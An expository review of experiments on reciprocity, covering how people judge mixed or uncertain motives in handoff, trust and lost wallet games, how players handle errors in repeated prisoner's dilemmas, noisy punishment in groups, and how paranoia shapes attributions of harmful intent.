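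Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich recruited 7,792 American adults online and analysed the 6,983 who passed two attention checks.

| What the first mover gave up | First movers who handed over | Second movers who kept 20 and gave 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (dictator game) | – | 19.8% |
| 35 cents | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| 70 cents | 32.6% | 59.2% |

This order matched the model's prediction, which Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich had registered in advance. With about 650 second movers in each handoff game and 320 dictators, both steps are statistically reliable. A handoff that might have been selfish raised generosity by 31 percentage points, and removing the doubt added only 8 or 9 more. So more than three-quarters of the response to a plainly kind act remained when the motive was in doubt. That is close to the 71% that remained in Cox and Deck's game, where the trust itself might have been an accident.

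The 8-point difference may not be entirely due to motives. A first mover who receives only 20 loses 15 cents by handing over in one game and 50 in the other. A second mover who thinks nobody should lose by relying on them has a stronger reason to be generous after the larger loss, whatever the first mover's motive. Shi's students, who returned cooperation more often when the first mover had given up more, may have reasoned this way. Varying the amount given up could separate the two explanations. In the model, the score depends only on whether the helper gained or lost, so giving up 45 should earn no more gratitude than giving up 35, and giving up 55 should earn as much as giving up 70. If people respond to the size of the loss, generosity should rise gradually.

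### Helping before the clock runs down

The timing of an act can also reveal its motive. In Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's other experiment, 235 students at the University of California, San Diego, played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each had $2 and could keep it or give it to their partner, who then received $4. In the standard version, the experimenters chose who moved first. In the second version, both players watched a countdown of 20, 60 or 120 seconds, and either could move at any moment. The first move stopped the clock, and the other player then responded. If neither player had moved by the end, both chose at the same time.

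In the standard game, a first mover who expects the partner to copy them earns $4 by giving and $2 by keeping, so giving may be purely self-interested. The countdown lets a player try for $6 by waiting for the partner to give and then keeping their own $2. Giving immediately rules this out, but a player who gives late may have been hoping for the $6. In the model, a giver's score is therefore close to +1 if they give quickly and falls towards 1 − θ the longer they wait.

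In the standard game, 21 of 31 second movers (68%) repaid a first mover who gave. When a player gave within the first fifth of the countdown, 30 of 33 partners (91%) repaid, and 21 of 22 repaid when the player gave within the first tenth. The time on the clock does not change anyone's payoffs, so payoff comparison cannot explain this difference.

Some of the 33 partners may have been following their own plan rather than answering a kindness. Players were keen to give under the countdown, where 34 of the 39 moves in the first fifth were gifts, compared with two-thirds of first moves in the standard game. Some partners were therefore probably about to give when the other player gave first. The samples are also small, and the difference between 68% and 91% comes to about seven people in a group of 31.

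The evidence on slow givers is weaker still. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich estimate from a regression that partners repaid 97% of instant gifts but only 8% of gifts made just before time ran out. They point out that anyone who received a late gift had also chosen to wait, so these partners may simply have been less cooperative people.

### Taking away the hope of a reward

Earlier experimenters varied whether a helper could hope for anything in return. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, went furthest by comparing first movers who chose to trust with first movers who had no other option. They found behaviour that theories based only on earnings could not explain. But a forced move has no motive, so the result shows that choice matters, not whether people can distinguish genuine kindness from self-interest.

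In *Testing Theories of Reciprocity* (Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini, 2007), 96 students in Milan played a giving game in pairs. Each player had 20 tokens. The first mover could send some to the second, and the experimenters tripled the gift. The second mover could then send tokens back on the same terms. Half of the first movers knew about this second stage before they gave. The others learned of it only afterward, so they could not have been hoping for a return, and the second movers knew that.

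First movers sent 7.6 tokens on average when they knew a reply would follow and 4.5 when they did not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who knew gave about two-fifths of their average gift in the hope of a return. Second movers therefore had good reason to be suspicious, and their replies partly reflected this. Each chose a reply to every possible gift before learning the actual one. The correlation between gift and reply was 0.35 when the first mover might have been seeking a return and 0.52 when that was impossible. Six of 24 second movers ignored the size of the gift in the first case, compared with one of 24 in the second.

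The median reply, however, was 4 tokens in both groups. Removing the selfish motive made people more responsive to the size of the gift, but not more generous overall. Whether the difference in responsiveness is statistically reliable depends on the test used. In the journal version, Stanca and colleagues (2009) conclude that people reciprocate strategic kindness less strongly. Orhun (2018), in *Perceived motives and reciprocity*, reaches the same conclusion from two further experiments, in which people reciprocated the same helpful act less when the helper was more likely to have a strategic reason for it. Orhun adds that stronger incentives to help may not make people better off overall, because they reduce the gratitude that help earns.

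Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich propose that the average is unchanged because second movers disagree about whether a given gift is kind. Take a first mover who sends 5 of 20 tokens with no prospect of a return. Compared with each of the 15 larger gifts, this hurts the recipient and benefits the giver, which scores −1 + θ. Compared with each of the 5 smaller gifts, it scores +1. The average is −½ + ¾θ, which is positive only if θ is above two-thirds. Someone who expects people to be selfish sees the gift as kind, while someone who expects kindness sees it as unkind. Their opposite reactions partly cancel out, so a weak average response can hide strong individual ones. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure each person's θ separately, for example from handoff games, and then check whether it predicts how that person responds to small gifts.

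### Kindness that pays, and no discount

Strassmair (2009), in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?*, found that people did not repay a gift less when the giver had more reason to hope for a reward. In a trust game with 100 participants in Innsbruck, the first mover could send up to 20 points, which the experimenters tripled. A lottery then decided whether the second mover could send anything back, with a known chance of 80% in one group and 50% in the other. Models of intention-based reciprocity predict that second movers return more in the 50% group, because a first mover who sends money at those odds expects less in return. Second movers returned more to people who had sent more, but for any given gift they returned about the same in both groups.

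Woods and Servátka, in *Nice to You, Nicer to Me*, varied the helper's profit in a version of the lost wallet game, which resembles the handoff game except that the second mover can divide the money freely. At a New Zealand university, 154 students played in pairs. The first mover could let the second mover divide $20 or opt out, which left the second mover with nothing. Opting out paid the first mover $4 in one group and cost them $2 in the other. Second movers rated the choice to let them divide the money as more generous when it meant giving up $4 (3.30 on a five-point scale) than when it avoided the $2 loss (2.73), but they gave back almost the same amount in both cases, $5.45 and $5.42.

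Woods and Servátka tried again with 222 students and a different game. A first mover with 10 points could keep them, or give them up and let the second mover divide 10 tokens between the two players. Each token was worth 3 points to the second mover. It was worth 2 points to the first mover in one group and 6 in another, so giving up the 10 points could leave the first mover with up to 20 points in the first group and up to 60 in the second. Second movers might give more tokens when they are worth 6 simply because each one does the other person more good, so in a third group, chance set the value at 2 or 6 after the first mover had decided.

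| Value of a token to the first mover | Share of points given when the first mover knew the value | Share given when chance set it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (little to gain) | 27.0% | 20.7% |
| 6 points (much to gain) | 40.4% | 50.1% |

People gave more to helpers who knew they had little to gain and less to helpers who knew they had much to gain, as they would if they discounted self-serving kindness, but neither difference is statistically reliable. Woods and Servátka conclude that theories of reciprocity can largely ignore self-serving motives, and they suggest that second movers give helpers the benefit of the doubt. However, their second experiment had only about 25 to 50 second movers in each condition, and its results are as consistent with a modest discount as with none.

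### What separates the two sets of results

Sample size is part of the answer, because an experimenter would need more than 500 second movers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that between 51% and 59%. Only Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's handoff games had that many. Strassmair asked second movers to decide only if the lottery allowed it, so if the lottery followed its odds, the study compared about 16 people with about 15.

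A small sample cannot explain why the average amounts in the lost wallet game differed by only 3 cents. The helper's expected gain matters here. When opting out paid $4, letting the second mover divide the $20 returned $5.45 on average, so it was still the profitable choice. Woods and Servátka called this choice selfless because it raised the second mover's highest possible earnings by more than the first mover's. In Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's model, by contrast, a typical first mover in either group helped both players and scores 1 − θ, so repayment should be the same in both groups. Unlike the lost wallet game, their own handoff games varied whether the helper could expect a profit or a loss.

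The same calculation makes Strassmair's result less surprising. If a first mover sends all 20 points, the second mover holds 60. To break even on average, the first mover would need to get back 25 points when the chance of a reply is 80%, and 40 when it is 50%. If both players expected the second mover to return a third of the 60, sending the points would lose points on average in both groups, and no selfish person would have done it. Selfishness could explain the transfer in the 80% group but not the 50% group only if they expected a return of between 25 and 40.

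| Experiment | Could a typical helper expect to profit? Purer motive / mixed motive | Repayment: purer motive / mixed motive |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich, handoff games | No / yes | 59% / 51% were generous |
| Stanca and colleagues | No / yes | Correlation with the gift 0.52 / 0.35, same median reply |
| Strassmair | No / only if the expected return was large | No difference found |
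| Woods and Servátka, lost wallet game | Yes / yes | $5.45 / $5.42 |

People seem to give less credit to a helper who expected to come out ahead, but how far ahead seems to matter little. This reading fits the four experiments, though their designers gave a different reason. Woods and Servátka report that other researchers who varied the first mover's alternative in the lost wallet game also usually found no effect on what second movers gave back. That counts against this reading if some of those alternatives were worth more than second movers typically returned, because the reading would then predict an effect. One proposed explanation is that second movers ignore the alternative because the sum they divide never changes, but second movers in the handoff games did respond, even though the sum there was always 70 cents.

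Woods and Servátka's second movers rated a self-serving choice as less generous but gave back just as much. Some of Strassmair's second movers reported more appreciation when a reply was less likely, but this did not affect how much they gave back. People can apparently recognise a mixed motive without thinking that it reduces what they owe.

### Older puzzles

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich argue that mixed motives also change how we should interpret some familiar results. When two people play a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, cooperation usually starts high and collapses near the end. Many economists have taken this as evidence that people do not really want to repay kindness, since a long history of cooperation should prompt more cooperation in return. But a player near the end can conclude that the partner cooperated only to keep a profitable arrangement going, which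 leaves little kindness to repay. Selfish players who cooperate only while it benefits them would produce the same collapse, so the pattern is consistent with reciprocity but is not evidence for it.

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich suggest that some proposers in the ultimatum game make fair offers because they enjoy having them accepted, not only because they fear rejection. In two experiments in which everyone played both roles, people who offered more also demanded more as responders, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40. Levine's model predicts the opposite, since altruists should make high offers and accept low ones. But people who dislike unequal earnings in either direction would also make generous offers and refuse low ones, so these correlations do not favour reciprocity over payoff comparison.

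### Why the model does not extend to harm

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich state that their model is unsuitable for hostile acts, and the taking game shows why. Suppose that victim and taker both begin with 70 cents, and that the taker takes 20 while expecting the victim to pay 10 to remove 30 from the taker. The victim ends with 40 and the taker with 60, so taking hurts them both and scores −1. Punishing also hurts both and scores −1. The scores multiply to +1, which gives the victim a utility of 40 + 60λ. If the same 10 cents removed 50 from the taker, the victim's utility would be only 40 + 40λ, so under the model an angry victim prefers the weaker punishment. Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich suggest adding their scores to Rabin's model or to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, in which people who have been hurt want the other person to have less.

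People may still discount harm that is self-serving. Marczyk's participants rated destroying someone's points for no gain as more immoral than taking them for profit, as we would expect if self-interest partly excuses harm. But participants who ended up behind punished taking at least as often as destruction. Harming someone for profit has a milder motive than harming them for nothing, but it also leaves the other person richer, so a victim who compares earnings has more reason to punish it.

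## What happens when mistakes occur in a repeated dilemma?

When moves in a repeated game sometimes go wrong, two people who answer every defection with defection can keep retaliating long after a single accident. In experiments where cooperation pays well, most cooperative players avoid this by not retaliating against a first defection. When they can see what the partner meant to do, most ignore accidents, and they cooperate about as much as players whose moves never go wrong. Dislike of unequal earnings explains little of this behaviour. But reciprocating is also profitable when two people expect to meet again, so these results do not show that people care about intentions for their own sake.

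### How one mistake spreads

Tit-for-tat is the simplest way to reciprocate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose Anna and Ben both do this. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 8, while defecting changes neither score. In round 2 Anna means to cooperate, but a random error turns her move into a defection, and Ben sees only the defection. The table shows what happens under tit-for-tat and under two more patient strategies. Anna's move comes first, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

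| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both wait for a second defection | Ben retaliates, then Anna forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C / C | C / C | C / C |
| 2 (Anna's error) | D / C | D / C | D / C |
| 3 | C / D | C / C | C / D |
| 4 | D / C | C / C | C / C |
| 5 | C / D | C / C | C / C |
| Points in rounds 2–5 | 12 / 12 | 26 / 16 | 18 / 18 |

Under tit-for-tat, Ben copies Anna's defection in round 3 while Anna copies Ben's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 3 points a round instead of 6, although neither ever wanted to stop cooperating. Only another error can break the pattern, and it may make things worse. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect every round. When each move has a one-in-eight chance of being reversed, the chance that a given player cooperates falls from 88% in round 1 to 71% in round 3 and 55% in round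 8, and keeps drifting towards 50%.

Leniency means not retaliating against a first defection. In the third column Ben is lenient, so the accident interrupts cooperation for only one round. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing the partner. Tit-for-tat players forgive in a limited way, since they cooperate as soon as the partner does, but Anna and Ben cooperate in different rounds. In the last column Anna ends the cycle by accepting Ben's retaliation in round 3 and cooperating anyway in round 4, which she has reason to do if she knows the mistake was hers.

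Tit-for-tat also evens out earnings. Anna's accident puts her 10 points ahead, and Ben's defection in round 3 brings them level again. Defecting saves Ben the 2 points that cooperating costs, so he has reason to do it whether he wants revenge, dislikes being behind, or is selfish and thinks no further than that round. We can learn more about Ben's motives if he is lenient, because he then gives up 2 points to help someone who has just got 10 ahead.

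Ben may still do well to wait for a second defection before retaliating, since two in a row are much stronger evidence than one that Anna means to defect. Suppose that nine partners in ten mean to go on cooperating, that one in ten has decided to defect from now on, and that an eighth of all moves are reversed. After one defection, the chance that it was an accident is 56%. After two in a row, the chance that both were accidents is only 16%. But others can exploit a player who waits. Without errors, someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, so they never face retaliation.

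### What people do when moves can be reversed

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play a series of these games in a laboratory at Harvard. After each round, the same pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In most sessions, a computer reversed each intended move with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units. When the benefit was 3, the only equilibrium was for everyone to defect, so a selfish player who expected others to be selfish had no reason to cooperate. At the higher benefits, cooperation could also be an equilibrium.

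The table covers each person's last four partners, by which time players had some experience of the game. "Lenient" is how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. "Forgiving" is how often players who had started to defect in response went straight back to cooperating.

| Benefit to partner | Chance of reversal | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
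| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The last three rows are the most useful for separating the motives. A defection against a cooperator always opened a gap of 10 units, whether or not errors were possible. Someone who responded only to that gap would have retaliated about equally often in all three conditions. But players did not retaliate against a first defection 42% of the time when it had to be deliberate, and 66% to 77% of the time when it might have been an accident. Many wrote in a later questionnaire that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Fudenberg and colleagues could not explain why leniency was slightly more common when errors were rarer.

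Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used by listing twenty, assuming that each person followed one with occasional lapses, and finding the mixture that best fitted the choices. At the highest benefit with no errors, they found no sign that anyone waited for two defections in a row before retaliating once. When each choice had a 1/8 chance of being reversed, they estimated that 20% of players used this strategy, 7% used tit-for-tat, and 23% always defected. Only a third of players in games with errors used strategies that depended on at most the previous round, compared with three-quarters in games without errors.

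Players did not adopt the strategy of cooperating when both had made the same move in the last round and defecting otherwise. This strategy recovers quickly from an error, because both players defect once and then resume cooperating, and it was an equilibrium when the benefit of cooperation was highest. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate right after mutual defection.

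Tit-for-tat did better in practice than it did for Anna and Ben. Given how others played at the highest benefit, a tit-for-tat player could expect 29.0 units per partner and a player who waited for two defections could expect 29.7, a difference well within sampling error. Many tit-for-tat players met lenient partners who did not retaliate. The damage was greatest when both players were strict. Against a tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating would earn more than copying if the benefit was 4 or more.

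These findings come from one laboratory and mostly from students, but Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications. The replication counted as successful because it found a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

### Showing what the partner meant to do

Lenient players may be trying to infer their partner's intention from a few unreliable moves. If so, they should need less leniency when they can see the intention. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran new sessions of the game in which 84 people saw both the move their partner chose and the move the computer carried out.

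| Benefit to partner | Errors, intention hidden | Errors, intention visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% cooperated | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 59% cooperated | 75% | 78% |

Seeing intentions restored cooperation to about its level in games without errors. Most players seem to have ignored the results of their partner's moves. When the partner's choice and the result differed, 82% of replies matched the choice. An estimated 77% of players at the low benefit and 69% at the high benefit used strategies that ignored results. Players also used simpler strategies when they could see intentions. At the high benefit, leniency towards a first defection fell from 66% when intentions were hidden to 55% when they were visible.

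A selfish player has good reason to respond to intentions and disregard accidents, because doing so is the equilibrium with the highest payoff when the game is repeated and intentions are visible. In a one-shot game, a selfish player would ignore both intentions and results. Rand and colleagues suggest that reciprocity between strangers may be a habit that people acquire in lasting relationships, where it benefits them.

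Wording may also partly explain why players in the repeated game blamed each other for bad luck less than people did in some of the one-shot experiments with dice. The instructions for the repeated game described reversals as errors, whereas some experimenters have described luck as a lottery attached to each choice. Rand and colleagues asked 96 other people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how intentional a bad result was when the person had chosen to cooperate. They rated it 2.27 when the instructions spoke of errors and 3.33 when they spoke of a lottery.

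The players who responded to results did so in opposite ways. At the low benefit, about 15% were punitive, counting an accidental defection as a defection even though they could see the partner had meant to cooperate. At the high benefit, about 19% were tolerant. They retaliated only if the partner had both meant to defect and succeeded, so they overlooked attempted defections that the computer had turned into cooperation.

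Rand and colleagues suggest that the punitive players may have disliked falling behind, or may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and start defecting first. The data cannot distinguish the two explanations. An accidental defection put the victim 5 units behind at the low benefit and 10 at the high benefit. If dislike of the gap were the only motive, there would have been more punitive players at the high benefit, but the estimates show none there. Rand and colleagues reply that punishing was also riskier at the high benefit, because players lost more when a partnership broke down.

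The evidence for the tolerant pattern is weaker. When a partner had meant to defect, players at the high benefit cooperated 36% of the time if the move came out as cooperation and 28% if it did not, a difference that could be chance. Players who cooperated after an accidental cooperation may have judged the partner by the payoff, since the attempted defection had done them no harm, or they may have taken the accident as a chance to start again. Attention to results did not fade with practice. At both benefits, the estimated share of players who used both intentions and results was larger with the last four partners than with the first four.

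Outside the laboratory, people usually have to rely on what others say they intended. In Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017), *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, players of a repeated game with errors could send a message stating their intended move. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when the returns were low. Since a player can claim an accident at no cost, a statement of good intentions is probably most useful when the partner already has a selfish reason to want cooperation to continue.

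### Does a dislike of inequality explain the strategies?

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested payoff comparison directly, using data from the 278 people who had played with a reversal rate of 1/8. They calculated what each of eleven common strategies would earn against the mix of strategies people used. They then recalculated these earnings with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, setting α, the weight on earning less than the other player, at 2 and β, the weight on earning more, at 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt had argued that many experiments fit a population in which some people have these weights and the rest care only about money. The table shows the results for some of the strategies at the highest benefit.

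| Strategy | Share of players | Expected earnings per partner | Value to an inequity-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| Retaliate after two defections in a row | 20% | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Retaliate after three in a row | 9% | 29.6 | 9.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Defect first, then play tit-for-tat | 0% | 28.8 | 20.9 |

An inequity-averse player would have preferred the last strategy, which nobody seems to have used. The strategies of waiting for two or three defections were popular and earned good payoffs, but they have much lower values once the formula includes a penalty for inequality, because they do badly against a partner who always defects. Without errors, a player who waits for two defections cooperates twice with such a partner, loses 4 units and falls 20 behind, for a value of −4 − 2 × 20 = −44. A tit-for-tat player cooperates only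 once, loses 2 and falls 10 behind, for a value of −22. Someone who disliked being behind this much would therefore retaliate quickly.

At the lowest benefit, always defecting was best for both money-maximisers and inequity-averse players, yet more than half of players used cooperative strategies. Dreber and colleagues conclude that inequity aversion explains none of the common strategies better than the pursuit of money does. Three other sets of weights gave similar results. If players compare earnings after every round instead of at the end of each partnership, inequity-averse players would do best at the two highest benefits with a lenient strategy that tolerates one bad round and defects forever after two in a row. However, only 2% and 5% of players used this strategy at those benefits.

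Maximising money does not fully explain players' choices either. Between 14% and 23% of players always defected at the three higher benefits, although this earned less than most cooperative strategies. Dreber and colleagues think these players never learned how cooperative others were, because they never saw how a partner would respond to steady cooperation. Players who gave a stranger some money in a $6 dictator game at the end of the session had cooperated more at the lowest benefit, where cooperation did not pay, but not reliably more at the others. In a survey, roughly three-quarters or more of players rated earning the most points in the long run above helping their partner as a reason to cooperate.

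Dreber and colleagues tested payoff comparison and simple generosity. They did not measure a wish to return kindness, and they say they cannot rule out motives based on intentions. They argue that simple reciprocity would lead people to retaliate at once, but that assumes the victim sees the defection as hostile. A reciprocator who thinks the defection was probably an accident would wait before retaliating. In a repeated game, this person may behave the same way as a selfish person who wants to keep a profitable partner.

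This is also why the result is weak evidence about one-shot games, where a selfish second mover has no reason to reciprocate. In a repeated game, returning cooperation brings more cooperation, and the money this earns can outweigh a modest dislike of inequality. That dislike would still affect choices between strangers.

### Giving a little more than one received

In the Harvard games, an error could turn cooperation into defection or defection into cooperation. Many everyday accidents, such as a traffic jam before a meeting, can only make a person look worse. Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (2009), studied this kind of accident in a computer game where two players took turns delivering each other's parcels through a city. Each second on the road earned the deliverer €0.60 and cost the parcel's owner €1.40. The money was hypothetical, but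 higher earnings improved the chance of winning a gift certificate. The partner was a computer program, and a roadblock sometimes delayed its delivery by 7 seconds. Participants saw only how long the delivery took.

In the second of two studies, with 122 participants, one version of the partner matched the participant's last delivery time and another delivered 4 seconds faster than that. Suppose that the participant also copies the time they see, and that a roadblock delays the partner in the second trial. These would be the partner's delivery times in seconds:

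| Trial | Matching partner | Generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 (roadblock) | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 |

Two people who match each other exactly never recover the 7 seconds lost to a roadblock, and the next roadblock delays them further. A generous partner makes up for the delay within two trials. In the experiment, roadblocks delayed the partner in three of the nine trials. Participants with a generous partner became more cooperative as the game went on, while those with a matching partner did not. The average difference between the two groups over the whole game was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so generosity seems to take time to work.

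Roadblocks also changed what participants thought of the partner. On seven-point scales, trust in the matching partner fell from 4.17 without roadblocks to 3.18 with them, while trust in the generous partner barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.22. Participants' ratings of how much the matching partner had wanted to earn more than they did rose from 2.84 to 5.23. Klapwijk and Van Lange class matching as a way of keeping outcomes equal, but a few accidents made the matching partner seem to want to get ahead, even though the program followed the same rule in both conditions.

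A generous player has to accept ending up with less than the other person. Delivering 4 seconds faster costs the deliverer €2.40 and saves the other person €5.60, so the generous player falls €8 further behind in each trial than if they had matched. Someone who strongly disliked having less would find this hard to keep up. In the first study, with 204 participants, the partner who was always quick also kept most of the participants' trust despite delays, and participants did not exploit it as people often exploit unconditional cooperators in other games. Klapwijk and Van Lange suggest that people may be more impressed by help that takes effort than by a gift of tokens. The partners in both studies were programs with fixed rules, so neither study shows how many people would choose to be generous.

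When people can choose how much to give, they may follow a rule called ambiguous reciprocity. They give more than they received after a low transfer and less than they received after a high one, but never give less in reply to a larger transfer than to a smaller one. "Ambiguous" here refers to the pattern of replies, not to unclear intent. Suppose that two people can each transfer up to 10 and that both reply with 3 plus 0.4 times what they last received. After an accidental transfer of 0, the replies are 3, then 4.2, then about 4.7. After a transfer of 10, they are 7, then 5.8, then about 5.3. Both sequences approach 5, so the rule repairs accidents but also erodes full cooperation. In evolutionary simulations, strategies of this kind can invade populations of cooperative reciprocators, and uncooperative strategies then replace the invaders.

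### Punishment that misfires in groups

In a group, members who want to punish a free rider without hurting everyone else need a separate way to punish, and that can go wrong too. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2021), 320 people from 41 countries played an online public goods game in groups of four for 20 paid rounds. Each player had 10 coins per round. The experimenters doubled contributions and shared them equally, and players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each coin spent on punishment normally removed 3 from the target, but in the noisy conditions it removed a random amount that averaged 3 and, in the noisiest condition, ranged from 0 to 6.

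| | No noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Players contributing at least 8 of 10 coins | 62% | 31% |
| Chance of punishing someone in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Spent on punishing people who had contributed more than the punisher | 0.42 coins | 0.93 coins |
| Average earnings per round | 10.1 coins | 5.6 coins |

Players spent more on punishment when its effect was unpredictable, but targeted it less well. They were less likely to punish people who had contributed far less than they had, and more likely to punish people who had contributed more. Everyone saw the exact contributions, so they were not mistaking cooperators for free riders. Punishers were uncertain what effect a punishment would have, and the people they punished were uncertain how severe it was meant to be.

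Inequity aversion cannot easily explain the punishment of high contributors. They earn less than the punisher before any punishment, so punishing them usually widens the punisher's lead. Revenge is a more likely motive, because players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing others in the next. These players could not see who had punished them, and may have guessed that it was the high contributors. Salahshour and colleagues did not design the experiment to find the cause, but they suggest that arbitrary punishment seems unfair and provokes spite, and that people lose faith in a norm when it is enforced erratically.

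Other experimenters gave people inaccurate information about others' contributions, which is closer to an accidental defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found that people remained very willing to punish even when this information was highly inaccurate, and that beyond a small amount of noise punishment could not establish cooperation. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, moderate noise led to escalating punishment when all members could punish one another. This kept cooperation going for longer but wasted a lot of money, and members often punished cooperators. When only one party could punish, cooperators were seldom punished, but the group did not cooperate more.

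Group members' readiness to punish on poor evidence contrasts with the patience of the Harvard players, possibly because a punisher risks less in a group. A player who retaliates against an innocent partner in a prisoner's dilemma may lose that partner's cooperation for the rest of the game. In a group, the punisher pays a small fee and shares any resulting loss of cooperation with the other members.

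## Do people assume the worst, or use doubt as an excuse?

When a stranger keeps money they could have shared, most people see greed and very little wish to hurt. More suspicious people see more malice in the same act and punish more. Doubt can also serve as an excuse, since someone who wants to keep the money has a reason to think badly of the person they owe or to blame the outcome on chance. The evidence that people use doubt this way is mixed. In one trust game, having an excuse raised the share of trustees who kept the larger sum from 6% to about 40%, but in another it made no difference.

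### Competitive players expect competition

A defection in a prisoner's dilemma is hard to interpret because a player who keeps their £10 may hope to end up with £40 or may only fear ending up with nothing. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (1970), Kelley and Stahelski drew on earlier experiments with the game to argue that a player's own style affects what they expect of others. In their account, cooperators believe that some people cooperate and others compete, while competitors believe that everybody competes.

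Their explanation depends on how the game unfolds over several rounds. If a competitor defects from the start against a cooperator, the cooperator loses for a round or two and then defects as well. The cooperator will also meet partners who cooperate, but the competitor sees nearly every partner end up defecting and doesn't notice that they are responding to the competitor's own defection. On this account, people who assume the worst have often helped cause it.

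Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, retested the idea that competitors expect others to compete, because earlier tests had left its validity in some doubt. Even if competitors do expect this, it may be because they assume others are like them, or because the belief is useful in making their own defection look like self-defence.

### Selfish or hostile?

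A dictator who keeps everything may want the money, want the other person to have less, or both. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, asked people to rate these two motives separately. They first gave 3,229 people on Mechanical Turk a questionnaire about suspicious thoughts that scores paranoia from 32 to 160. Most people score low, and the average was about 51.

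At least five days later, 2,397 of them took part in a dictator game over 50 cents. The dictator could split the money equally or leave the receiver with nothing. Some participants were receivers and others only watched. After learning what the dictator had done, they rated from 1 to 100 how much the dictator wanted to earn more and how much the dictator wanted to reduce the receiver's bonus. Across fair and unfair dictators, the average rating was 72.5 for self-interest and 20.5 for harmful intent.

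Raihani and Bell's regression estimates can be converted into the odds of a participant giving a higher rating:

| Change | Odds of a higher self-interest rating | Odds of a higher harmful-intent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator is unfair instead of fair | × 42 | × 1.8 |
| Money starts with the receiver, so the dictator takes it instead of keeping it | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| Participant scores about 46 points higher on paranoia | × 0.9 (could be chance) | × 2.3 |

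An unfair split made the dictator look much more selfish but only somewhat more hostile. Participants saw more hostility when the dictator took money than when the dictator failed to give it, even though the final payoffs were the same (second row), so earnings alone don't explain their judgments. The most paranoid participants distinguished less between the two and saw more hostility in both.

Paranoia affected ratings of harmful intent in the same way for observers and receivers. Raihani and Bell had expected a stronger effect among people who had lost money themselves. Because they didn't find this difference, they suggest that paranoia involves a low opinion of people in general, beyond any feeling of personal threat.

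Later experiments found the same split between ratings of harmful intent and self-interest. In *Paranoia and conspiracy*, players of a trust game rated pairs of opponents. They saw more harmful intent in close-knit pairs, and paranoid players saw more of it in all pairs, but neither closeness nor paranoia affected ratings of self-interest. In the repeated dictator games of *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, the more paranoid people were, the sooner they gave high ratings of harmful intent, even to dictators who were always fair. Their ratings of self-interest did not rise any sooner.

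People seem to be less sure when they call someone malicious than when they call someone greedy. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* fitted a statistical model of learning to the ratings that 1,754 people gave over 18 rounds with three partners. Higher ratings of harmful intent went with more uncertainty, and higher ratings of self-interest with less. Paranoid people's ratings also depended less on their past experience with the partner, so a good record may protect a friend less when the other person is suspicious.

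### Do the ratings predict punishment?

*Conflict and cooperation in paranoia* (Raihani and Bell, 2017) reports a follow-up with 2,132 of the same people. The dictator now had 55 cents and could send any amount to the receiver, who had 5 cents. Receivers could pay 5 cents to remove 15 from the dictator, and they decided in advance which donations they would punish.

Of 1,544 receivers, 44% would punish at least one donation. More paranoid receivers were more likely to punish, with the odds rising by about 60% for the same large difference in paranoia. Among those who punished, the more paranoid also punished more generous donations. Harmful-intent ratings from the earlier game accounted for part of the link between paranoia and punishment. Raihani and Bell added this unplanned analysis at a reviewer's suggestion. The ratings also concerned a different dictator, so they measure how readily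 a person sees malice in general, not how they viewed the person they punished.

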